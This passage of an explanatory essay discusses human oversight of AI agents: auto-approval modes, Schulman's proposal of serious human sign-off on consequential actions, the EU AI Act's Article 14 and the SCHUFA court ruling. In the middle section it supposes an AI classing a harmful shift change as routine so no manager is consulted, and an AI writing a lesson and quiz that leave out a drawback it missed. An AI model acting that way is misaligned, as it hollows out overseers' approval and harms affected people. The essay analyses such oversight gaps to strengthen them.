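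An organisation may also lose a safeguard without deciding to. Hightower (2026), who writes a newsletter for engineers, points out that a company with the written policy "the developer approves each action" no longer has that control once auto mode is on. Administrators can set a different default, but only if they notice the change.

### Asking about every important decision

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed asking people less often but much more seriously. In his short talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), he imagined AI systems capable enough to run companies and worried that competition would push people to hand over more and more decisions. He suggested that such a system should ask for human approval before any consequential action. He called this a leash, though he admitted the word was slightly wrong because the model would enforce the limit on itself.

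To approve an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, so just clicking "OK" wouldn't count. The AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them to check that they understood. If each approval took ten minutes, one person could give 48 in an eight-hour day, while Anthropic reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions daily. The scheme therefore depends on defining "consequential" narrowly.

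Schulman said that people would have to supply that definition, and his examples were a transaction above a certain value and an action that significantly affects someone, such as firing them. The first is easy to check, but the second requires judgement, and the model would usually make that judgement because it enforces the rule. An AI that reorganises a team's shifts might class the change as routine even though one employee can no longer collect a child from school. It would then not consult the manager, who would have no reason to ask about the change.

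Developers could reduce this problem by having a separate system apply the definition and letting the people affected challenge its classifications. The acting model would then no longer decide alone what counts as important.

The quiz has a similar weakness. If the AI writes both the lesson and the questions, a perfect score shows only that the person understood what the AI told them. An AI that had overlooked a drawback of the action would leave it out of both, so the person would need another source, such as an adviser who opposed the action or direct access to the records.

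Schulman himself called the idea deeply flawed and expected heavy pressure to drop it because it would slow things down. The commercial pressure is already visible in coding. Anthropic says that auto-mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, and in *Running auto mode in production* it reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. A company that believes the 25% figure has a reason to want Claude to interrupt developers less often. But the mode may not have caused the whole increase, because more ambitious developers may have adopted it first.

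Schulman thought the most serious flaw was political. Once regulators define which decisions need a person, every occupation has a reason to lobby for its own decisions to be included. He gave the comparison of the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. The list of consequential decisions could then grow to protect jobs, and reviewers would again face many requests that don't need their judgement.

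### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the Act as requiring overseers to stay alert to over-reliance and to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and override or reverse them. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, so Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review every case.

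This duty doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for assuming that human oversight works and for not clearly defining what it requires, which leaves the bodies that write technical standards to fill the gap. For hybrid pipelines, one important thing left undefined is who selects the cases that reviewers see.

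In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a related problem in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Under the opposite ruling, the agency could have said that it had decided nothing, while the lender might have been unable to explain the score.

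The SCHUFA ruling matters because EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or consent makes such a decision lawful, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. After SCHUFA, an organisation can't avoid these rules just by having an employee sign off on a score. If a reviewer sees the AI's verdict and nearly always follows it, as people often do, the decision may still count as solely automated.

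It is less clear whether the ruling covers a score that only determines who reviews a case, since SCHUFA's score strongly influenced the outcome. If a high score sends a loan application to an officer who reviews it from scratch, the officer can still decide either way. But if a low score means automatic refusal, the applicant has a much stronger claim that the score was the decision.
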